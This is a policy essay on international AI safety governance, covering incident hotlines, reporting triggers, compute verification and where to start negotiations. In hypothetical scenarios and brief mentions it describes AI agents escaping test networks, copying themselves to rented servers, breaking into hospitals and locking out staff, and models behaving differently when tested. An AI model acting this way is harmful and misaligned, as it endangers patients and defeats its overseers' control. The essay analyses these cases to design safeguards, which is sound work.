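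Access to models is the hardest thing to share, because a safety tester's use of a model looks much like a distiller's. The American agencies that accused Chinese firms of distillation also said the firms bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic lets about 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, use its Mythos model to secure their software, and that the company refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

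American testers don't face this problem, since they can download most Chinese models. Under an agreement to test only published models, the United States would therefore learn far more about China's best systems than China would learn about America's. China might accept that for a while, but it could fairly complain.

### What an incident notice should say

The US–China incident channel still has no published rules on what to report. Good rules would not delay reporting until somebody is hurt. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's law mostly require reports only after harm occurs. Under the California law, stolen model weights count as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer can tell that its weights were stolen but not what the thief does with them.

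Four triggers would probably be enough:

- an AI system has entered computers in the other country without permission, or probably has
- a developer cannot promptly stop a system that is running outside its own servers
- someone has stolen the weights of a model that its developer's own tests rate as dangerous
- a model has given real help toward a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and the user could strike abroad

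Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, suggested unauthorized access as a likely trigger in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The other triggers adapt Gomez and colleagues' proposed conditions for immediate escalation. None of the triggers depends on intent, because investigators rarely know it in the first hours.

A company could be required to tell its own government within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect one of these events, and the government could then have six hours to tell the country affected. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows more time, with two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A country that suspects a foreign spy agency may need the information sooner than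 that.

Under these deadlines, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach around August 13 instead of September 10. That would still have been eight weeks late, because a deadline can't speed up reporting of an incident before someone finds it.

Triolo points out that the deadlines would also need to be backed by domestic law. Most countries' rules are too vague for that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that most provisions on serious incidents name a body to report to but leave the trigger for reporting or the deadline undefined. Only two of Australia's 45 relevant AI provisions covered serious incidents.

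Each government should name one office that answers day and night, with staff who can read a server log. For the 2024 talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander think this mismatch pushed the talks toward politics and trade. The same mismatch would be worse on an emergency line. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command.

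The office that receives an incident notice could have an hour to confirm receipt and a day to say whether it has seen the same activity. Neither government should publicly blame the other in the meantime. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* also argues for using a technical channel first and attributing the incident publicly later. Both governments should agree that a notice is not an admission of wrongdoing, because otherwise their lawyers are likely to delay messages.

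### The nuclear model, and one notice filled in

The closest existing model is the treaty that governments adopted in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded. It has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The treaty text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers private companies' facilities as well as the state's. When a release of radioactive material is likely and may cross a border, a state must notify the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith", even if no one has been hurt yet. Every party must also have a contact point available at all times.

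The treaty is weaker on replies. The country that sends a notice must answer questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, but the countries that receive it don't have to acknowledge it. The treaty also sets no deadline in hours. Its list of facilities doesn't include weapons, although states may report other accidents if they choose. An AI agreement would probably treat military AI the same way, so it would leave out the ship.

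AI incidents don't produce anything like radioactive fallout. Swedish instruments picked up radiation from Chernobyl before Moscow announced the accident, so a government that hides a large release can expect its neighbors to find out. An AI agent's victims may never notice it. Incident notices are therefore more valuable for AI than for nuclear accidents, but governments can also more easily get away with not sending them.

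The last column of this table is an invented notice from the United States to China, arranged by what the nuclear treaty asks for.

| What the nuclear treaty asks for | Invented AI notice |
|---|---|
| Time, place and nature | Began about 14:00 UTC on March 3. Developer found it at 02:30 on March 4. An AI agent entered the office network of a power company in Guangdong. |
| Facility or activity involved | A private American company's security test. No government agency took part. |
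| Assumed or established cause | Assumed: the agent used a software flaw to leave the test network. |
| What was released, and how much | The agent copied 212 passwords. The developer has found no changes to equipment. |
| Likely spread | Copies ran on three rented servers. Two are off. The third may still be running. |
| Protective measures | Developer shut down the test. Power company should reset passwords and block the attached server addresses. |
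| Further information at intervals | Next update at 15:00 UTC on March 4. |
| Information given in confidence | The power company's name. |

It would also help to state how sure the sender is of each point, here high for the source and low for the third server. Another line could list what the sender has left out, such as the model's name, size and instructions, so that the recipient doesn't mistake an omission for a lie.

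This notice would tell China that an American company has a model able to escape that test network. The power company's own logs would reveal much of that anyway, so the notice itself would give away less. The software flaw is harder to handle, because Chinese engineers need to know about it to protect their systems, but Chinese hackers could use it until everyone has installed a fix. The developer should warn the software's maker at the same time, and the notice could include only the details needed to block the flaw's use.

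A spy agency could also abuse the system by passing off its own operation as an accident. The recipient can check the times and addresses in the notice against its own records and ask for more of the developer's logs, but a careful agency might still deceive it.

### How to check a promise

Checking a promise is harder than sending a warning, because the other side may be trying to deceive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, says inspectors need to establish that owners declared their uses of AI chips accurately and that no large uses went undeclared. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

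Declarations come first, because inspectors need a claim to check. Suppose two countries promise to declare every training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses figures that put one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in realistic use. A data center with 10,000 of these chips would reach the threshold in about 28 hours. If the owner declares one run of that size in a month, but power meters show the chips were busy for all 30 days, they did about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and roughly 96% of the work needs another explanation.

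The owner will say, often truthfully, that the chips were answering customers' questions. Inspectors could then pick some of the declared jobs and rerun them on computers that both sides have secured, to see whether the results match. They could also require that the cables between the chips be fast enough for answering questions but too slow for ordinary large-scale training, at least with the methods of 2025.

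| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Intrusion | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of large runs | Contradictions with other evidence | Whatever nobody declares | Low | Could start now |
| Satellites and power records | Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more | Small sites, and what the chips do | Low | States can do this already |
| Cameras and guards at data centers | Chips moving in or out | What the chips do | Medium | Feasible within two years |
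| Sensors and network taps | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Sites without them | High | Unsolved technical problems |
| Security features in chips | Detailed records of each chip's work | Older chips, and tampering by a supplier | High | Basic versions exist; secure ones are years away |
| Evaluators inside developers | Skipped safety steps, unreported models | Other laboratories, and what staff hide | High | Possible within one country; no rival would admit the other's |
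| Parallel testing | Dangerous abilities in published models | Unpublished models | Low | Could start now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects that many people know about | Small, loyal teams | Medium | Little technology needed |

The estimate for cameras and guards comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Data centers already have fences and cameras, so the main difficulty is sharing them with another country. Tamper-proof features inside chips are further off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing good ones would take two to five years, and they saw no significant progress in the following year.

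Evaluators working inside an AI developer can see more than cameras can. Private industry already uses a similar arrangement, with two resident government inspectors at each American nuclear plant. But Beijing has little reason to trust an American evaluator's report on an American laboratory, even if the evaluator is independent of the company. A rival's evaluator would be more credible to its own government but would learn far too much. Each country might instead use its own evaluators with a shared checklist, which would provide weaker evidence but is more feasible.

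Joint testing has worked among allies. The American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in 2024. Rivals could start more safely by separately testing the same published models. Zeng, a Chinese researcher, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is based in Britain, also call for evaluations whose evidence other countries can compare and review. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, which would mislead both sides equally. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Brookings discussion that this problem would be a good subject for technical exchange, along with building test environments that models can't escape.

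Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowers and interviews as the methods closest to being ready for use. It is unclear how well they would work against a government. An engineer in Shenzhen who told foreign inspectors about a secret project could go to prison, and so could one in California if the project was classified.

### Trying the checks between two countries first

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until it is safe to do so. They propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations, requiring approval for those above 10²², and monitoring every group of more than 16 H100 chips. They admit that governments are not ready for this, so they sketch a hypothetical six-stage path to these rules and beyond.

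In the first stage, the American and Chinese presidents would issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks and elections. Each country would also track its own chips, publish limited figures and start research on verification.

In the second stage, the two countries would set up secure lines between senior officials and give each other advance notice of large training runs. Once a year, each would confidentially tell the other what its most consequential AI systems are for, what they can do, what hardware they run on, and where its data centers are, without disclosing weights or algorithms. Other countries could then voluntarily report how many large data centers and models they have, using the format the first two had already tried.

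Inspections would come in the third stage. While the United States and China negotiated the ban, they would test methods of checking how chips are used. Other countries would make safety commitments and help pay for research. The full agreement would apply to everybody who joined only in the fourth stage, with a technical body running the checks. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council above the technical body. The remaining two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building the advanced systems.

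An advantage of this order is that each side can compare the other's disclosures with its own satellite pictures before anything important depends on them. A country caught lying about a data center would lose its partner's trust but would not yet have a military lead. But the jump from annual letters to inspections of working data centers looks too big. A visit to one old data center in each country would be a sensible step between them, much as trial inspections came before the chemical weapons ban.

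Checks that satisfy two great powers may not satisfy other states. Baker and colleagues point out that third parties find national intelligence hard to verify. Brazil, for example, would have to trust American or Chinese pictures of a suspicious building unless the technical body had its own inspectors.

By the end of November 2026 the two governments had agreed to a communication line, a second-stage measure, but had not published the chip figures called for in the first stage. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the Brookings discussion that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the data it requires don't exist. Exchanging the chip figures would be a low-effort way to start collecting that data.

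### How a determined country could cheat

The largest data centers are difficult to hide. The chips at a site with 10,000 H100s use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes, and the site needs a substation and gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a site with 1,000 H100s, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

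Whether a hidden site matters depends on the limit an agreement sets. A site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶. A lower limit is safer if everyone obeys it, but it is also harder to check, because a cheat can break it with a site that nobody sees.

Sales records would help to find hidden chips, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought 100,000 to a million H100s into China, enough for at least a hundred hidden sites. Scher and colleagues would also allow lighter inspections at military and intelligence data centers, which no government would open otherwise, but these would be obvious places to cheat.

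A country could also split a training run among many small sites. This is inefficient today, partly because the chips have to exchange so much data. Scher and colleagues would ban research into more efficient ways of doing it.

Anyone who copies a model's weights avoids all these checks, because they don't have to train the model again. DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, more than the proposed ban would allow. Jointly monitoring the traffic that leaves a data center could make theft over the network harder, but someone could still carry a large model's weights out on a portable drive. Scher and colleagues accept that limits on training are not enough once existing models are dangerous to run. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much. That judgment is now out of date, because models have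 improved a great deal since then and AI now writes much of the leading laboratories' code.

The most damaging objection is that training a model of a given ability takes less computation every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, less than half the level at which their agreement requires approval. Sixteen H100 chips could do that training in three days. A single invention can reduce the computation needed even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

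Negotiators could lower the limits every year, but inspectors would eventually be checking ordinary office computers, which Scher and colleagues don't want either. They propose banning research that makes training more efficient. They think between thousands and tens of thousands of people can do this research, few enough to keep track of. To check the ban, American and Chinese officials would interview each other's researchers and place auditors in some of their organizations. The officials would be asking a rival's best scientists about their newest ideas, which both governments have more reason to protect than anything else in the exchange.

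## Should governments start with two countries, a few, or all?

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to test their checks on each other before other countries take on full obligations. Many people who worry about the same dangers would instead go straight to the UN, start with governments that already trust each other, or run several sets of talks at once, each with its own purpose. The order matters because the countries that start usually write the first draft, and those that join later have to argue for changes to it.

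### Two first, then outward

Zheng Lefeng, whose essay is in the same Brookings collection as Chan's, calls cooperation between the United States and China necessary but "far from sufficient". Attackers can always look for the least regulated system, so Zheng values a deal between the two mainly as the start of a wider one. He proposes that they revive their official dialogue and focus on non-state actors. They would then agree on red lines, as they did on nuclear weapons in Lima, and promote them in regional and global forums. At the UN, they would press the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue to address misuse by non-state actors, spell out what each state must do to prevent it, and link the issue to the UN's counterterrorism work.

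The two governments revived the dialogue in September 2026 but have published no red lines on misuse. The plan is weakest on the move from two countries to many. Zheng wants the final regime to be broadly representative but does not explain why Brazil or India would accept red lines they did not help draw.

In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) proposes starting with the Lima principle that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and encouraging Britain, France and Russia to adopt it. China and the United States could then jointly promote statements at the UN. Sun would also extend the principle to other weapons that deter in a similar way, once Track 2 experts had identified them. He denies that this would create a "G2", a world run by two powers, but says that no framework can work without both countries.

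Much of the first step has already happened. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that all five recognized nuclear powers have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons use in some form, and that India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The five also meet regularly, and both Washington and Beijing have wanted to use those meetings for AI. In January 2022, Fu Cong, a Chinese arms control official, proposed adding AI to the agenda (The Japan Times). In 2024, Paul Dean of the State Department said that a norm of human control would be "very welcome" among the five (The News, Pakistan). The five would only have to merge their existing statements, but the result would add little unless it also defined human control.

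The UN step looks harder. On December 1, 2025, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23, which calls for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. Every nuclear-armed country voted against it or abstained. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani explain the reasons in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia thought the Assembly should wait until the nuclear powers had discussed the subject among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for command systems, and China's reasoning was similar.

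These objections partly support Sun's order, since the nuclear powers evidently want to write the text themselves. But 118 countries have already approved a text that is stronger than Lima's because it covers the whole command system, not only the final decision. Those countries may not welcome a weaker text from governments that refused to vote for theirs.

Others also argue for starting with the United States and China, based on history or on the two countries' power. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy center in Geneva, points out that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats before. An essay by the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead, according to a summary by aisafetychina.

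Scher and colleagues propose the most ambitious version. They estimated in 2025 that an American pause would leave about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The two countries would therefore have to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by imposing sanctions where those offers failed. Scher and colleagues expect this to work if both governments are very worried about AI, but neither seems to be that worried at present.

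### All first

People who would start at the UN think smaller deals do damage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, criticizes rules written by "small cliques" and argues that bilateral and bloc arrangements have made international rules less open and less coordinated. Each new arrangement can bring its own definitions and tests, and a country that already has a good deal with friendly countries has less reason to work for one that includes its rivals.

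Its Chinese and foreign contributors propose a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly. The platform would set standards, share warnings across borders and have some power to oversee how countries carry out their commitments. Binding conventions could gradually strengthen that power. Its emergency procedures would draw on the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report dangerous outbreaks. Experts would handle routine risks, specialist organizations would handle risks in their own fields, and national leaders would step in only for the gravest.

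This position has gained support outside China. On September 21, 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders back it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. They want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

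The leaders did not name any thresholds or say what the institution could do to a country that ignored it. For now, the call for a universal body comes from a middle-sized group. The United States and China, the two countries such a body would most need to restrain, did not sign, and neither Britain nor France was on the original list.

### A group of like-minded states first

Seven weeks later, on November 9, nine governments and nine companies signed a more detailed text, which the Dutch government has published in full as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

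The best argument for starting this way is that it includes the developers who run the models, and American companies can make promises without waiting for the US government. The developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and the governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

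The text is softer on warnings. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and sharing information quickly, but agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadlines. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that Google and Meta did not sign, and that nobody has explained how the signatories will enforce their commitments.

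"Like-minded" can mean two different groups. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers should cooperate, with British help, to gain influence that none of them has alone. Anthropic argues for a group led by the United States, whose allies would help it stay ahead of China. It warns that if Washington leaves loopholes in its chip controls, authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI and use the best models for repression. The worry about repression is serious, but Anthropic also competes with the Chinese firms that tighter controls would hold back. A middle-power group could work with Beijing on safety much more easily than a group meant to stay ahead of China.

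### Everything at once, divided by task

Few people set out this position in full, but some set out parts of it. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, wants governments to test their existing hotlines, open new ones that cover AI incidents, and update the notices they give each other of military exercises. It argues that many of these steps need only an understanding between two or more countries, so governments don't have to wait years for a treaty. Qi compares AI with public health, where national authorities, laboratories, international organizations and private companies each pass on part of the warning.

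One argument for working in several groups at once is that different risks need different numbers of participants. The United States and China could run a hotline for military scares while testing institutes compare their methods and a UN office helps poorer countries set up incident response teams. If a dispute over Taiwan shut down the hotline, the other two efforts could continue.

Working through several forums at once would spread officials thin, however. Sierra Leone can't send experts to six forums, and a government that wants to do nothing can say that another forum is handling the problem.

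### A hypothetical incident in three countries

In this hypothetical example, a firm in country A is testing an AI agent, which copies its control program onto rented servers in country C. The copies still need the firm's model, running in country A, to make each decision. The agent breaks into 30 hospitals in country B, looking for data it needs for its task. To keep its access, it changes the passwords on staff accounts, so nurses can no longer see which medicines their patients take.

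In the first hour, the hospitals see an intruder using addresses in country C, and nobody in country B has reason to suspect a link to country A. The firm hasn't noticed anything either. A direct line between A and B therefore doesn't help yet, however well the two governments run it. A call from B to C would help, because the company renting out the servers is there and can switch them off.

A small group could arrange that call if B and C were both members and kept officers on duty. A universal body would take far too long to meet, but it could have prepared a contact list in advance and kept it up to date. A list covering all 193 UN members would need 193 entries, while connecting every pair of members would take 18,528 separate lines.

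On the first day, the server company sees that the agent keeps contacting a model in country A. Somebody reaches the firm that runs the model, which cuts off the agent's access, and every copy of the agent stops. If the firm had published the model's weights, the copies could have run without its help, and investigators would have had to find each server.

The line between A and B is now valuable, especially if they are rivals, because a quick message can keep B from blaming A's spies. Chan told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would probably focus on incidents such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. But a line between A and B doesn't help hospitals elsewhere that use the same software.

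A small group of countries can warn its own members' hospitals about a software flaw. A universal body could warn hospitals everywhere, but sending details of the flaw to 193 governments would also give them to any hackers who work for those governments. The body would have to send advice on protection first and the details once a fix was ready.

In the first month, investigators in B want records from the firm and from the server company, which may delete its logs after a few weeks. If only A and B are talking, no neutral party can settle whether the firm was careless. They might also agree to blame the server company, since no one from C is there to object. A small group with common incident categories could compare evidence more easily, but B would have reason to doubt the group's findings if A was a member and B was not.

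A universal body could send experts from countries with no stake in the result to investigate an accident. The UN's scientific panel is not set up for this, because its members assess research. Governments would have to agree on who could enter which company's offices, and that could easily take longer than a month.

In the first year, somebody has to compensate the hospitals and prevent a repeat. A and B could settle privately, but other countries would learn little. A small group could write a common rule on shutdowns and compensation. The Paris signatories accept that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they have no scheme for paying victims. Only a universal agreement could require server companies everywhere to keep logs and answer urgent requests, so that the next escaped agent didn't end up in a country without such rules.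 But after a year, its members might still disagree about what counts as an incident.

How much the existing arrangements help depends on who A, B and C are.

| Firm, hospitals, servers | Governments on the US–China line | Governments in the Paris group |
|---|---|---|
| American, Chinese, Malaysian | The firm's and the hospitals' | None |
| American, Australian, Finnish | The firm's only | The server company's only |
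| Chinese, Canadian, French | The firm's only | The hospitals' and the server company's |
| British, Japanese, Norwegian | None | All three |

Companies could fill some of these gaps. If the American firm were OpenAI, which has signed the Paris text, it could warn Australia directly. Microsoft could switch off the servers it rents out in countries whose governments have signed nothing. But a small local server company probably wouldn't know about the declaration.

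### What critics say, and how well the replies hold up

Critics of starting with two powers fear that those two will write the rules for everyone. In aisafetychina's summary, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University objects to a system run only by the most technologically advanced countries and wants developing countries included. The fear is reasonable, since Scher and colleagues would at first limit their council to the two powers, partly because a smaller group can change the rules faster.

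Rules that leave out the United States and China would restrain almost nobody who matters, which is the usual argument for letting those two start alone. That argument shows only that they must take part, which they could do without drafting the rules alone. Whether they should draft alone depends on the subject. They can reasonably set up a hotline for reporting accidents by themselves, because it imposes nothing on a country like Indonesia. A list of models too dangerous to publish would limit which models Indonesia could use, so they should show other countries the list before it is final.

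Critics say small groups invite rival blocs, and an example came in November 2026. Within a week of the Paris signing, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. Beijing could easily see both groups as parts of one campaign, even though the United States did not sign the Paris text.

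The Paris group can reasonably deny being a bloc, because its text names no adversary, its members include Bahrain and Sierra Leone, and other governments can still endorse it. Whether this convinces anyone will depend on how the group responds if China asks to join, since turning down a government willing to accept the same duties would make it a bloc.

Talks that include every country may move too slowly to prevent the danger they are meant to address. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reports that experts at the UN talks on autonomous weapons spent much of 2025 trying to characterize the weapons, including debating whether to keep the word "lethal". *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, quotes the scholar Michael Horowitz's warning that such negotiations could become disconnected from "on-the-ground realities".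 Horowitz wrote in February 2026, after the United States, China, Russia and Israel had refused to sign a declaration on military AI in Spain. The UN experts in Geneva have two years just to draft a text on weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that one or two more years of progress at the current rate would probably produce AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

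Defenders of the UN can reply that it acts quickly when members vote by majority or when a disaster has just frightened them. However, a majority can pass a resolution without the support of key countries, and no nuclear-armed country supported Resolution 80/23. Countries including the Soviet Union agreed on a treaty on reporting nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl. It would be sensible for governments to have a draft AI treaty ready before a disaster happens.

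### When each starting point is the better choice

Starting with two countries is right when the danger lies mainly between them, as with an accident that one military could mistake for an attack. Two countries can also start alone on limits for the most capable models if no other country is close to building one. Scher and colleagues estimate that this lead would last a couple of years, but it would be much shorter if a company in either country published the weights of a model near the limit. The two governments would need to bring in the next few developers' governments before the lead ends.

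A small group is better when one of the two powers refuses to take part, or when the work depends more on companies and shared legal procedures than on cooperation between rivals. The group should choose work that is useful even if nobody else joins. Exchanging alerts is one example, because every hospital the group protects is a gain. A promise by nine governments to slow down AI development would not be useful unless others joined, since most frontier developers would be outside the group.

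Governments should start with all countries when a single country that stays out can undo the others' efforts and the duty is easy enough that few would refuse it. Naming a contact who answers at night is one such duty, and requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders may be another. Governments also need to include all countries, or at least hold an open consultation, before they try to bind countries that were absent when the rules were written.

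Running two-country, small-group and global efforts at once makes sense if their tasks are separate and they use the same definitions. If the US–China channel and the Paris group categorize incidents differently, a company such as OpenAI might have to classify the same escaped agent twice while it is still loose. Officials in both could avoid this by adopting one reporting form now, before either group has a procedure it is reluctant to change.
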